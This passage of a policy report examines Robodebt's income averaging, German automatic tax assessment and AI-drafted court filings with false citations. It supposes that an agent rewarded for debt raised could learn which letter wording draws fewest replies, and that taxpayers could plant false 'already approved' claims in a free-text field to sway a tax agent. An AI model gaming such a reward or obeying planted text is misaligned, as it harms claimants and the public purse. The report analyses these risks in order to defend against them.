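where *F* is the income a person may keep without losing benefit and *t* is the loss per extra dollar. The debt is zero if *Y*/*n* is no more than *F*. Someone who works all year at constant pay has no fortnights without income, so *k* is zero too. The method is therefore accurate for people with steady jobs and fails for casual and seasonal workers, who are more likely to need a benefit in the first place.

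The result also depended on the dates the employer reported. If the worker's employer had given the exact dates of her 13 fortnights, the program would have assigned all her income to the correct fortnights and found no debt. Employers did not have to give dates more exact than the tax year.

### Why so few people could disprove it

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years. Staff used to pick the roughly 20,000 files a year with the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to provide details. After the online system launched in full in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, according to the inquiry's overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

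How staff had chosen files mattered as well as how they had checked them. They had already examined the most suspicious files, so the remaining ones contained fewer real overpayments. When a method with a fixed false-alarm rate is moved from a suspicious group to everyone else, a larger share of its alarms will be false.

The person now had to prove the department wrong. Some had to find payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Former employers had closed or did not want to help. The department sent letters to old addresses and to online accounts that people no longer used, and deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number to push people online.

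In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. The department knew this before the launch and raised debts against those who did not answer. Answering could also lead to a debt. The letter asked people to confirm what their employer had paid them, and many did so because the yearly figure was correct, but the program then averaged it. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

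### Courts, refunds and the Royal Commission

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with that law. The proposal that went to the Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and said, falsely, that the method of assessing income would not change. From early 2017, newspapers carried many stories of people told they had debts they did not owe. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, reported that the debts the scheme raised were accurate, based on the available information, and ministers quoted that report for two years.

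Some people challenged their debts at a tribunal and won because averaging did not prove what they had earned. The department corrected their cases without appealing, but kept averaging other people's income. It did not have to explain this publicly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that the method was unlawful, but the department did not have the advice finalised.

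Two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first woman's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. In the second case, the court declared in November 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. The court's objection was to the evidence, and it would have applied equally if an official had done each calculation by hand. Full automation can be lawful where a statute allows it, as German law does for some tax assessments.

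The government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. It then settled a class action for A$112 million, and the Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The judge called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful.

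In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, found that officials had been dishonest and had colluded to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis. The settlement was reopened because of this new evidence. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the judge set aside the 2021 orders, admitted a claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers, and approved a further A$475 million. The judgment records many deaths connected to a Robodebt, and people who became mentally ill because of such a death can also claim.

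About 125,000 people have registered for the new settlement, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). In 2015 the government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Few individuals have faced consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One official intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while it was preparing the Cabinet proposal, and another misled the Ombudsman (National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026)). The commission cleared the other four and referred nobody for criminal charges. One woman, from whose bank account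 the scheme took A$11,500 without warning in 2017, told Michael West Media that this was deeply disappointing (*'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* (2026)).

### The rules Australia has adopted since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain the process in plain language, and outside experts could inspect the rules and algorithms. The Commission also suggested a body with the power to audit such systems. The government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle.

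Australia has adopted a narrower rule. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions a computer program makes or helps to make, and what personal information the program uses. The duty covers government agencies and simple rule-based software as well as AI, according to Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026). Breaches can lead to civil penalties.

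IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the information commissioner's office reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed automating decisions, and none had published a policy on the practice.

Disclosure alone would probably not have stopped Robodebt. Journalists and welfare groups had publicly explained the averaging error by January 2017, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. Publishing the program's rules before the launch might have helped more, because the government had not yet spent two years defending them. After the launch, somebody needed the power to order the department to stop, and the suggested audit body might have had it.

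A broader law is still being planned. In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions and keep a person accountable (OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026)). Such bills rarely pass without the government's support.

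One of the old problems has recurred in aged care. Since November 2025, human assessors have interviewed older people and entered their answers into software that sets their funding level. Some people whose health had worsened received a lower level of support after reassessment, and the assessors could not override the result. By the July report, the department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate had passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but the lower house had not.

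In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney, a law professor whose criticism of averaging influenced one of the tribunal rulings, finds that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper structural causes of systemic harm. He thinks they may help reduce that harm, though this has not been tested. The aged-care tool is evidence for his view, since the government introduced it after accepting the commission's recommendations.

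### What an AI agent would repeat

Like HMRC's matching rule, the averaging calculation was wrong for a whole group, in this case everyone with irregular work. An AI agent could repeat this error if it were instructed to treat averaged income as evidence. It could also make systematic errors of its own, because copies of a model tend to misread the same kind of document in the same way.

A capable agent might avoid the averaging error, though. Given a payslip, an employer's letter or a claimant's message that she only worked over the summer, it could infer that her income was uneven. Neither older program could use information that did not fit its required format.

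Replacing the fixed rule with an agent could make errors harder to predict and correct. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, point out that the algorithm was simple enough to make its harm entirely predictable, while systems that learn from data behave less predictably. The simplicity also helped the victims, because every averaged debt had the same defect and one court declaration was enough to undermine hundreds of thousands of them. If an agent had weighed each file differently, lawyers might have had to show what went wrong case by case. An agency that uses an agent should therefore keep enough records to rerun its old decisions and find all those that share a fault.

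An agent could help most by lightening the burden of proof on claimants. Having compliance officers check files, contact people and ask employers for details was expensive, and the predicted savings depended on dropping that work. An agent could do much of it cheaply for every file, and could write to or phone claimants in their own language. The agency would then have less reason to leave the investigation to the person it suspects.

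But an agent cannot get an answer from someone who has moved house, so the agency still has to decide how to treat silence. Michigan and Australia both treated it as grounds for an adverse finding. Under that rule, an agency recovers more money when nobody receives its letter than when the letter reaches an honest person with payslips. An agent rewarded for the amount of debt it raises would also benefit from unanswered letters, and might discover which wording gets the fewest replies. A safer rule would require evidence other than silence to establish a debt.

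The Royal Commission called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. This is true of the compliance officers, who collected new facts, but it is less clear that a person's approval at the end would have helped. In 2015 staff ran a manual version of Robodebt that also raised debts from the tax data when people did not respond, and Michigan's investigators upheld thousands of findings based on averaged wages. The approver of a supervised agent therefore needs authority to reject the agent's rule as well as individual results.

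AI agents would only partly improve appeals. An agent could explain a debt clearly, which neither the Australian nor the Michigan notices did, and help someone write an objection. But the Australian tribunal often reached the right answer, and the department applied each ruling only to the person who had appealed. Once a tribunal rejects a method, software makes it easy for the agency to find every decision that used it and suspend collection on all of them the same day, but someone must be obliged to order this.

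In Australia, nobody was clearly accountable for the scheme. One department ran it while another was responsible for the law, and each could rely on the other's assurances. Their lawyers, the tribunal and welfare groups all raised the problem, but none of them could stop the scheme. In Michigan, no official put their name to the findings that the computer made alone. Using an AI agent would add a software supplier and a model developer to those who could say that the decision was somebody else's. The agent might well flag the legal problem, as departmental lawyers did in 2014, but its warning would be no more effective than theirs unless a named official had to answer it before the next batch of letters went out.

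## Automatic tax assessments in Germany

German tax offices also issue binding decisions that no official has seen. Software checks an income tax return, calculates the tax and sends a notice of what the person owes or will get back. Unlike Robodebt, the practice rests on a statute that parliament passed for the purpose, and the software starts from what the taxpayer has declared.

The software that issues automatic tax assessments applies fixed rules. In December 2025 Social Democrats in the parliament of Baden-Württemberg, a state in the south-west, asked which law allowed AI systems to process 18% of income tax returns, a figure they attributed to the finance minister. The ministry replied in *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2026) that software had assessed 18% of the 2025 cases without an official, but that this software was not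 AI. It said tax offices used AI only to look things up and to summarise or translate public information.

### Rule-bound and discretionary decisions

As a general rule, a German authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement (Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*).

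An authority has *discretion* when the law lets it choose what to do once it knows the facts, such as whether to fine someone for a late form. It has a *margin of judgement* when courts accept its assessment within limits, as they do with examination marks. A decision is *rule-bound* when the authority has neither, so the law allows only one correct result. The German broadcasting fee is a simple case, because almost every household owes the same sum. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets broadcasters issue fee notices automatically, on the same condition as section 35a.

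Section 35a sorts decisions by whether the authority has a choice, which is a poor guide to how often software will get them wrong. Whether a translator bought a laptop for work or for her children has one correct answer in law, which a court can fully check, but finding it means weighing evidence. Waiving a €25 late fee may be discretionary and still take a clerk only ten seconds.

Tax offices follow a separate statute, the Fiscal Code. Since 2017, its section 155(4) has let them issue, correct or cancel assessments entirely by computer unless there is cause for an official to handle the case (LawEuro's translation, *The Fiscal Code of Germany*). Guckelberger (2024) notes in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that social security law has a similar rule and that most German states have adopted section 35a for their own authorities.

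Section 155(4) limits how software may handle choices, though it does not repeat the ban on discretion. For instance, a tax office may mark an assessment as still open to review, but the software may do so only if a finance ministry has ordered it for cases of that kind. Officials thus make the choice once for a whole group. German law also regards an official decision as an expression of the authority's will, and the code treats that will as formed when the computer finishes processing. Without this rule, a lawyer could argue that nobody had formed one.

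### How a return reaches an official

The Fiscal Code obliges tax offices to investigate each case, including facts in the taxpayer's favour. For returns that nobody reads, a *risk management system* carries out the first part of this duty by estimating whether a return needs further checks. The translation of the Code published by juris, a legal database, lists four minimum requirements. Officials must fully check a sufficient number of randomly selected cases, review every case the system flags, and be able to select other cases themselves. The authorities must also regularly test whether the system works as intended.

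Tax offices place taxpayers in risk classes based on past experience with them and the data on file. According to *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, 2021), a report by Rhineland-Palatinate's state auditors, the classes help determine how closely a return is examined and make automatic assessment easier. An official has to reconsider the class when the system reports a risk of lost tax.

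Taxpayers can take their own case out of the automatic process. Since the 2017 tax year, the return has had a free-text field for facts that go beyond the other entries or differ from them, according to PwC Deutschland's *Steuerfalle Freitextfeld?* (2025). Under section 155(4) (German text at Haufe), an entry there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Australia's averaging program had no such field where a seasonal worker could report that she had earned everything in summer. Similarly, outside tax, a Baden-Württemberg law (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2021) requires authorities that automate decisions to consider relevant facts a person reports, even if the automatic procedure would not have found them.

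The tax authorities keep the details of the risk rules secret where publishing them could endanger even-handed taxation. If people knew that the system accepted work expenses up to €1,500 without a check, for example, many would claim €1,490. Lutter and Kreth (2015), two tax judges who commented on the draft for the German judges' association, objected that secret rules and instructions moved too much power from parliament to the executive. Random selection makes it harder to exploit the rules, since no claim is certain to escape a check, but it does not resolve this constitutional objection. A court that never sees the rules cannot easily tell whether they single out some groups more than others.

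### What the auditors found

German tax offices assessed 16.7% of income tax cases automatically in 2024, up from 12.9% in 2022, according to the federal government's answers to members of parliament in Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025). In Baden-Württemberg the share was 15.9%, or about 750,000 of the 4.7 million cases reported in Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025). The average processing time there fell from 62 days to 50 in two years, although the number of cases grew by 14%. Automation probably contributed to the faster processing, but the figures do not show how much.

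State auditors have examined the system several times and reported on the officials' work as well as the software. Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg (2020) examined rental income, for which the risk check could handle at most seven properties. From the eighth property on, officials worked without it, and the auditors found clearly more errors in those cases. Landlords with that many properties also file more complicated returns, so the missing check explains only part of the difference.

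In Rhineland-Palatinate, auditors found faulty processing that had cost €175,000 in tax. Officials had no concrete instructions on how much to check or how thoroughly. More seriously, Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) concludes that careless processing left federal and state working groups without reliable data for decisions that affected the whole country, because they based their tests of the system mostly on the randomly selected cases.

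If officials miss half of the mistakes in a random check, they will report about half the true error rate, even with a larger sample. The tax authorities could measure the share of mistakes that officials miss by adding cases with known errors to the check.

*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), from Bavaria's court of auditors (ORH), is blunter. It repeats the ORH's finding that the system still had defects more than ten years after its introduction. It recommends better data and a review of whether to keep the risk classes, given their serious flaws. None of these audits gives an error rate for the assessments that the computer issues alone.

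### Why tax offices can accept errors

The earlier condition for when review is worth its cost gives part of the answer. Suppose an official's check costs €15 and officials catch 60% of mistakes. If 5% of the returns that look harmless contain a mistake worth €100 in tax, checking one saves €3 on average. If 30% of the returns that the system flags contain a mistake worth €400, checking one saves €72 on average. These invented figures illustrate why a tax office does better to check selected returns than to read every one.

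The possible harm is also limited. Most people in the automatic process are waiting for a refund or a modest bill, and a payment can correct most mistakes. Taxpayers supply the return themselves, and employers and other bodies that report data to the tax office must tell them what they sent. Every assessment must explain how to object. Taxpayers have a month to do so, free of charge, and the tax office must then re-examine the whole case. Waiting for the outcome is usually easier for someone whose refund is €80 too small than for a parent whose benefit has stopped and who has to find money for food. A large wrong bill can still cause hardship, because an objection does not by itself postpone payment.

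Automatic assessment relies on taxpayers reading their notices. A tax office should normally hear taxpayers before it departs significantly from their return to their disadvantage, but the Fiscal Code lets it skip the hearing for automatic decisions. An objection may then be the taxpayer's first chance to respond. Taxpayers rarely object to mistakes in their favour, so only random checks will find them.

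A new kind of return relies more on the taxpayer's attention. Since July 2026, single employees and pensioners without children have been able to file through an app that prepares a complete return from data the tax office already holds. They can check it, change it and send it with one click, according to Deutschlandfunk's *"Elster"-App* (2026). Steuertipps' *Steuererklärung* objects that people who receive a finished return tend to assume it is complete and correct. Steuertipps has a commercial interest because it sells tax software, but research on automation bias supports its objection.

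An employee with €2,000 of work expenses who accepts the standard allowance of €1,230 gives up a deduction of €770, worth about €230 at a tax rate of 30%. The tax office does not know about the expenses, so its software has no basis for flagging the return. The taxpayer now reviews the tax office's draft, and has more at stake than an official would but usually knows less about tax law.

### The French conditions

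France also allows some fully automatic administrative decisions. In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the Constitutional Council reviewed a provision that allowed more of these decisions, in a law adapting French data protection to the GDPR. It upheld the provision because of its safeguards, and added that the authority must control the software and any changes to it well enough to explain to a person, in detail and intelligibly, how the software handled their case. An authority may therefore not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

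France's conditions do not apply in Germany, but they are a useful test of both the present tax software and a possible successor.

| French condition | Present German tax software | Agent built on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The decision states that an algorithm made it, and the authority explains its main features on request | Partly: general information on tax office websites; tax rules public, risk rules secret | Possible for the agent's task, hard for the model |
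| An appeal leads to a decision that does not rest on the algorithm alone | Yes, if an official decides the objection | Yes, on the same condition |
| The software uses no sensitive data | Often no, since church tax depends on religion | No, and it might also read medical bills |
| The authority controls the software and can explain each result | Yes for the tax calculation | Doubtful |

Once its supplier has finished training it, a language model stays the same until someone replaces it, so a tax office that froze one version could argue that it controlled the changes. But an agent that keeps notes on earlier cases and consults them later may start to decide cases differently without anybody approving the change. The tax office would have to switch off this memory or treat every change to it as a change to the program.

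The condition that decisions be explained is harder to meet, as it is for a lender's agent, and dividing the work would help here too. The agent could turn receipts and letters into entries, such as "course fee, €340, paid in March", and the present software would apply the tax rules. The taxpayer would see the entries in the notice. If the fee was actually €430, they could object and an official could correct it, even though nobody could explain exactly why the model misread the figure.

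That division works less well where reading a document involves a legal assessment. If the agent classifies a language course in Spain as a holiday, it has in effect refused the deduction. Because the question is rule-bound, section 35a's ban on discretion would not exclude it from automation. The same agent might still answer it differently on two runs, although the law requires equal cases to be treated equally.

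### Whether to widen the limits

Section 155(4) does not specify a technique, so it does not clearly exclude AI. But its wording reserves for officials the task of reading what people write in the free-text field, which language models are unusually good at. An agent could sort those entries, compare them with the attached documents and propose a result, with an official approving each one. Parliament would probably have to change the law to let an agent decide them alone.

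The main argument for widening the limits is a shortage of staff. German tax offices had about 6,900 unfilled posts in 2024 and about 96,900 full-time equivalent staff. In its bill proposing automatic assessments (Deutscher Bundestag, 2016), the government similarly warned that without reform the tax administration might in the medium term no longer fulfil its duties as the constitution requires.

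Heinzten, a law professor, also argues for a constitutional limit. Under this argument, taxation has to be lawful and uniform, so the state must not cut its tax staff so far that they can no longer investigate, and it has to evaluate the systems it uses. The Social Democrats in Baden-Württemberg welcomed automation in principle but raised concerns about the rule of law and people's control over their own data. Neither position rules out agents, but Heinzten's would require enough officials to check what they do.

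Experience with agents in public offices offers limited guidance. The filing agent that Safin and Balta describe sorts and forwards documents, which is very different from issuing a tax bill. According to research they cite, supervising agents is difficult in practice because public bodies tend to rely on occasional approvals and separate compliance units, whereas an agent works continuously and across departments. Tax offices are better prepared than most public bodies because the law already requires them to draw random samples and test the system.

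Tax offices would need stronger safeguards for an agent than for their present software, because some taxpayers would try to influence it. Someone could write in the free-text field that an official had already approved the deduction, and tell others if it worked. A fixed program should therefore limit how much tax the agent can waive in one return. Even with a limit of €50, tax offices could lose €37.5 million if 750,000 people used the same trick, so they would also have to compare entries across returns and stop the agent when similar wording suddenly spread. People who gained from the trick would not object to their assessments, so officials would have to catch it by checking random cases more carefully than auditors found them doing in Rhineland-Palatinate.

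## AI agents in legal work: false citations and an AI-based law firm

Unlike a binding German tax assessment, which software can issue without anyone's signature, a court filing must be signed, and the signer vouches for its contents. In American federal courts, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a signature certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. English lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court. Both duties apply regardless of who or what wrote the draft. An agent that drafts court papers is therefore formally supervised, but the supervision is worth little if the signer has not checked the papers.

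### Mata and Ayinde

The first well-known failure was *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline, saying a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. His lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without looking them up. When the airline's lawyers could not find the cases, Mata's lawyers filed copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He found bad faith because the lawyers had avoided learning the truth and then misled the court.

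In the leading English case on false citations, Frederick Ayinde took the London Borough of Haringey to court for failing to house him while it reviewed his case. His barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five cases that did not exist. When the council's lawyers asked for copies, Haringey Law Centre, which had instructed her, dismissed the problem as minor citation errors. In April 2025 Mr Justice Ritchie ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. He thought the legal argument was good and could not see why anyone would support it with a fake case.

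In *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), two senior judges in the High Court then considered whether to start contempt proceedings. Forey denied using AI to write the document but could not coherently explain where the cases came from. The judges concluded that she had either deliberately included fake citations or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Either would have been enough for contempt. They decided against proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were open questions about her training and supervision, but they referred her to the barristers' regulator.

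In the second case, a claim for £89.4 million, a solicitor cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on it. One fake decision was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. The High Court said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that heads of chambers and managing partners must make sure they do. It listed the possible consequences, from public criticism and costs orders to contempt and a referral to the police.

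Forey's failure to explain the false citations shows why a firm needs an audit trail for research as well as for decisions. If the system records which tool proposed each case and who opened the full text, the firm can tell the court within an hour where a false citation came from.

### How many cases, and what happens to the lawyers

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases in November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on such material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total therefore counts a mild warning the same as a suspension and leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed.

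In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The quarterly number of cases has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better models, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The newest models almost never invent academic references, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, though many people still use older ones. Some of the fall could also be due to delay, since decisions are added to the database only when someone finds them.

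Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Errors other than invented cases may be harder to spot. A failed search can make an opponent suspect that a case was invented, but they would have to read a real case to notice that its summary is wrong.

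Sanctions vary widely. People without lawyers usually get a warning. In Canada, where they account for 83% of the decisions, 42% of cases ended in a warning and 35% without any recorded sanction, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). Vaquill found a financial penalty or fee award in 158 of the 587 American entries that involved lawyers, with a median of $3,000. The largest was $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where counsel deleted the fake cases but left in the statements of law they were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months, and said it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI when they corrected the filing.

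False citations can harm clients more than their lawyers. In the trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, 14 of the 60 cases in one brief did not exist, and the lawyer cited more fake cases while explaining himself to the court. The judge entered a default judgment against his client, who lost without a trial. The lawyer later had to pay $38,878 in fees and costs, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

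Judges have also issued orders with false citations. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi case that a federal appeals court took away from a judge in October 2026 because the judge's order cited a non-existent decision and quoted invented legislation. A law clerk had used an AI tool for the draft. The opposing side and the judge can catch an invented case in a brief before it does harm, but an order takes effect at once.

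### Why lawyers still do not check

Looking up a citation takes about a minute, and lawyers have known about false citations from AI since 2023. Some of those whom courts have sanctioned had already been warned. Some lawyers still skip the check, for several reasons.

Citation checks can fail because each person in the process expects somebody else to do them. In an Illinois case described in Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, a partner used ChatGPT and knew that other partners would review her text. They did, but the lead lawyer did not regard checking cases as part of his final review. Having more reviewers did not help because none of them had the specific job of opening the cases. The firm's policy required lawyers to review AI output meticulously, and some of them, including the partner, had published articles on the danger. The court ordered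 the firm to pay $50,000 and the partner $10,000.

Some lawyers also ask AI to do the checking. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk in Louisiana caught fabricated quotations in a first draft, and the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and then filed the result without reading it. A language model without access to the judgment cannot look up the correct wording, so it can only write a more plausible quotation.

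The fine alone also gives a weak incentive to check citations. Suppose a lookup costs $5 of a lawyer's time, the AI invents 1% of its citations, and the penalty is the median $3,000. If courts notice every fake, checking a citation saves an average of $30 in fines. If they notice one in ten, it saves $3, less than the cost of the lookup. The saving would also fall to $3 if courts noticed every fake but a better model invented only one citation in 1,000. Lawyers have other reasons to check, such as their reputation and the client's case, but the incentive from fines weakens as models improve. At a 1% error rate, a brief with 40 citations has a 33% chance of containing at least one fake, if the errors are independent.

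Requiring lawyers to certify that they have checked their citations adds little, because a careless lawyer will sign the certificate too. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a lawyer swore that she had manually compared citations with legal databases. The judge concluded that she could not have, because any manual check would have exposed the fakes instantly (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, 2026).

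Software can do the simplest part at almost no cost. The Free Law Project, an American charity, offers free tools that compare citations with real court records. A firm could build such a lookup into its filing system and block any document that contains a citation the program cannot find. The program could also compare each quotation with the text of the judgment. Together these checks address the types of error that make up 73% of those in the analysis above. They would raise some false alarms, which a person would have to resolve, because no database has every decision.

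The remaining quarter are real cases that do not support the argument, and someone has to read them to find that out. Reading 40 judgments for ten minutes each takes almost seven hours, which nobody will do for a minor motion. Citing 12 cases instead would cut the work to two hours, so a firm could reasonably limit how many authorities its agent may put into a draft.

Specialised legal tools reduce the problem without removing it. They retrieve real documents before they answer, yet UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that tested leading products and found errors in 17% to 33% of answers. Those products are now old, but in April 2026 an American appeals court dealt with errors by a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a tool sold to lawyers, and warned that the risk remains even with trusted suppliers. In England, the large firm Pinsent Masons reported itself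 to its regulator after twice misleading a court by relying on output from an internal AI system. A ban on public chatbots alone would not have prevented either case.

### Garfield.Law

Garfield.Law, an English law firm, dealt with false citations by not letting its AI suggest citations. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised it in spring 2025 as the first firm to provide legal services purely through AI. Philip Young, a former commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, founded the firm to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court.

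The system takes a claim from the first reminder to the trial. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm* lists its launch prices: £2 for a "polite chaser", £7.50 for a formal letter before action, and £50 for the claim form and the particulars of claim, which set out the case. If the debtor defends the claim, the system also handles document exchange, drafts witness statements and prepares the hearing file.

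The SRA attached importance to four safeguards.

| Safeguard | Error it can catch or prevent | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The client approves each step | Wrong amount, wrong debtor, a payment already received | A breach of court rules |
| The system may not propose case law | Invented or misdescribed cases | A legal point that the claim needs |
| Solicitors check samples of the output | Faults that recur across many claims | A rare fault in a claim outside the sample |
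| Named solicitors answer for the firm | None directly; they have a reason to make the other safeguards work | |

Garfield is a supervised agent at the approver level because its clients approve its work, though clients are unusual approvers. A café owner owed £900 knows the facts better than any solicitor but may not know whether the letter meets the court's requirements, which the solicitors can check. Clients and solicitors can therefore each catch errors that the other would miss, unlike two bank employees who read the same screen.

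The ban on case law is a minor limitation in this field, because most small debt claims depend on whether the parties had an agreement, whether the claimant did the work and whether the customer paid. Garfield could not apply the ban as easily to claims that depend on precedent.

The firm's prices explain why its solicitors check only a sample of outputs. At £200 an hour, a £2 letter pays for 36 seconds of a solicitor's time and a £50 claim form for 15 minutes. Young said at the launch that he would check every output at first and move to sampling later. If solicitors checked 5% of 600 claims and found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 10%. To show that it was below 1%, they would need to check about 300 claims and find no errors, so a small firm should keep checking everything for some time.

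By June 2026 Garfield had processed more than 600 claims and recovered about £500,000, according to Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026). It had also won its first trial, for Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant who was owed £7,000 by a hospitality business. The business hired solicitors and brought a counterclaim. Garfield's system did the legal work before the trial, including four witness statements, and the firm then instructed a human barrister, Dominic Li. On 14 May, after a three-hour hearing, Wandsworth County Court awarded her the money and dismissed the counterclaim (Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026)). She had paid Garfield about £400.

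Li called the AI-drafted documents more than sufficient for the trial, and said that advocacy remains a fundamentally human activity. The case shows that the system can prepare a contested claim well enough to win. We can't tell from the totals how often it makes mistakes, because Garfield reports the money recovered but not how many claims failed or needed correction.

They also would not reveal mistakes that hurt the other side. The alleged debtor neither approves Garfield's work nor pays for it. If a debtor does not respond to a claim form, the claimant can ask the court to enter judgment without a hearing, and an unpaid judgment can damage the debtor's credit record for six years. Australia's Robodebt scheme also treated people who did not respond as owing money, though there the agency itself decided that the money was owed. Garfield's solicitors should therefore sample undefended claims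 most heavily, since nobody else will examine them.

Few firms have followed. The International Bar Association's *Future of law* names LawFairy as a second AI-enabled firm that the SRA has authorised. It also mentions that Utah and Arizona allow new kinds of legal business and that some Canadian provinces let companies test legal services in a controlled setting.

### Who may conduct a case

In English law, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves certain legal work for authorised people. This includes the "conduct of litigation", such as starting a claim and taking the formal steps in it. An unauthorised person who conducts litigation for somebody else commits a crime. People may conduct their own cases, so a claimant may copy a chatbot's draft into a claim form. General legal advice is not a reserved activity, so a company may offer a chatbot that advises tenants without becoming a law firm.

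A dispute over unpaid legal fees tested how far authorised people may delegate. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys sued Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart through another firm, Goldsmith Bowers. Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026) recounts that the person who signed the particulars of claim did not hold a practising certificate. In September 2025 the High Court held that unauthorised staff could support an authorised solicitor but could not conduct litigation, even under supervision. The ruling alarmed the profession because many firms had long relied on experienced but unauthorised staff to run cases.

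The Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 31 March 2026, holding that an unauthorised person may carry out tasks that amount to conducting litigation if an authorised individual keeps responsibility for them. In law, the authorised individual is then the one conducting the litigation. Delegation requires proper direction, management, supervision and control, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal confirms unauthorised individuals can lawfully perform tasks*. The appropriate level of supervision depends on the circumstances, and the court left the details to the regulators.

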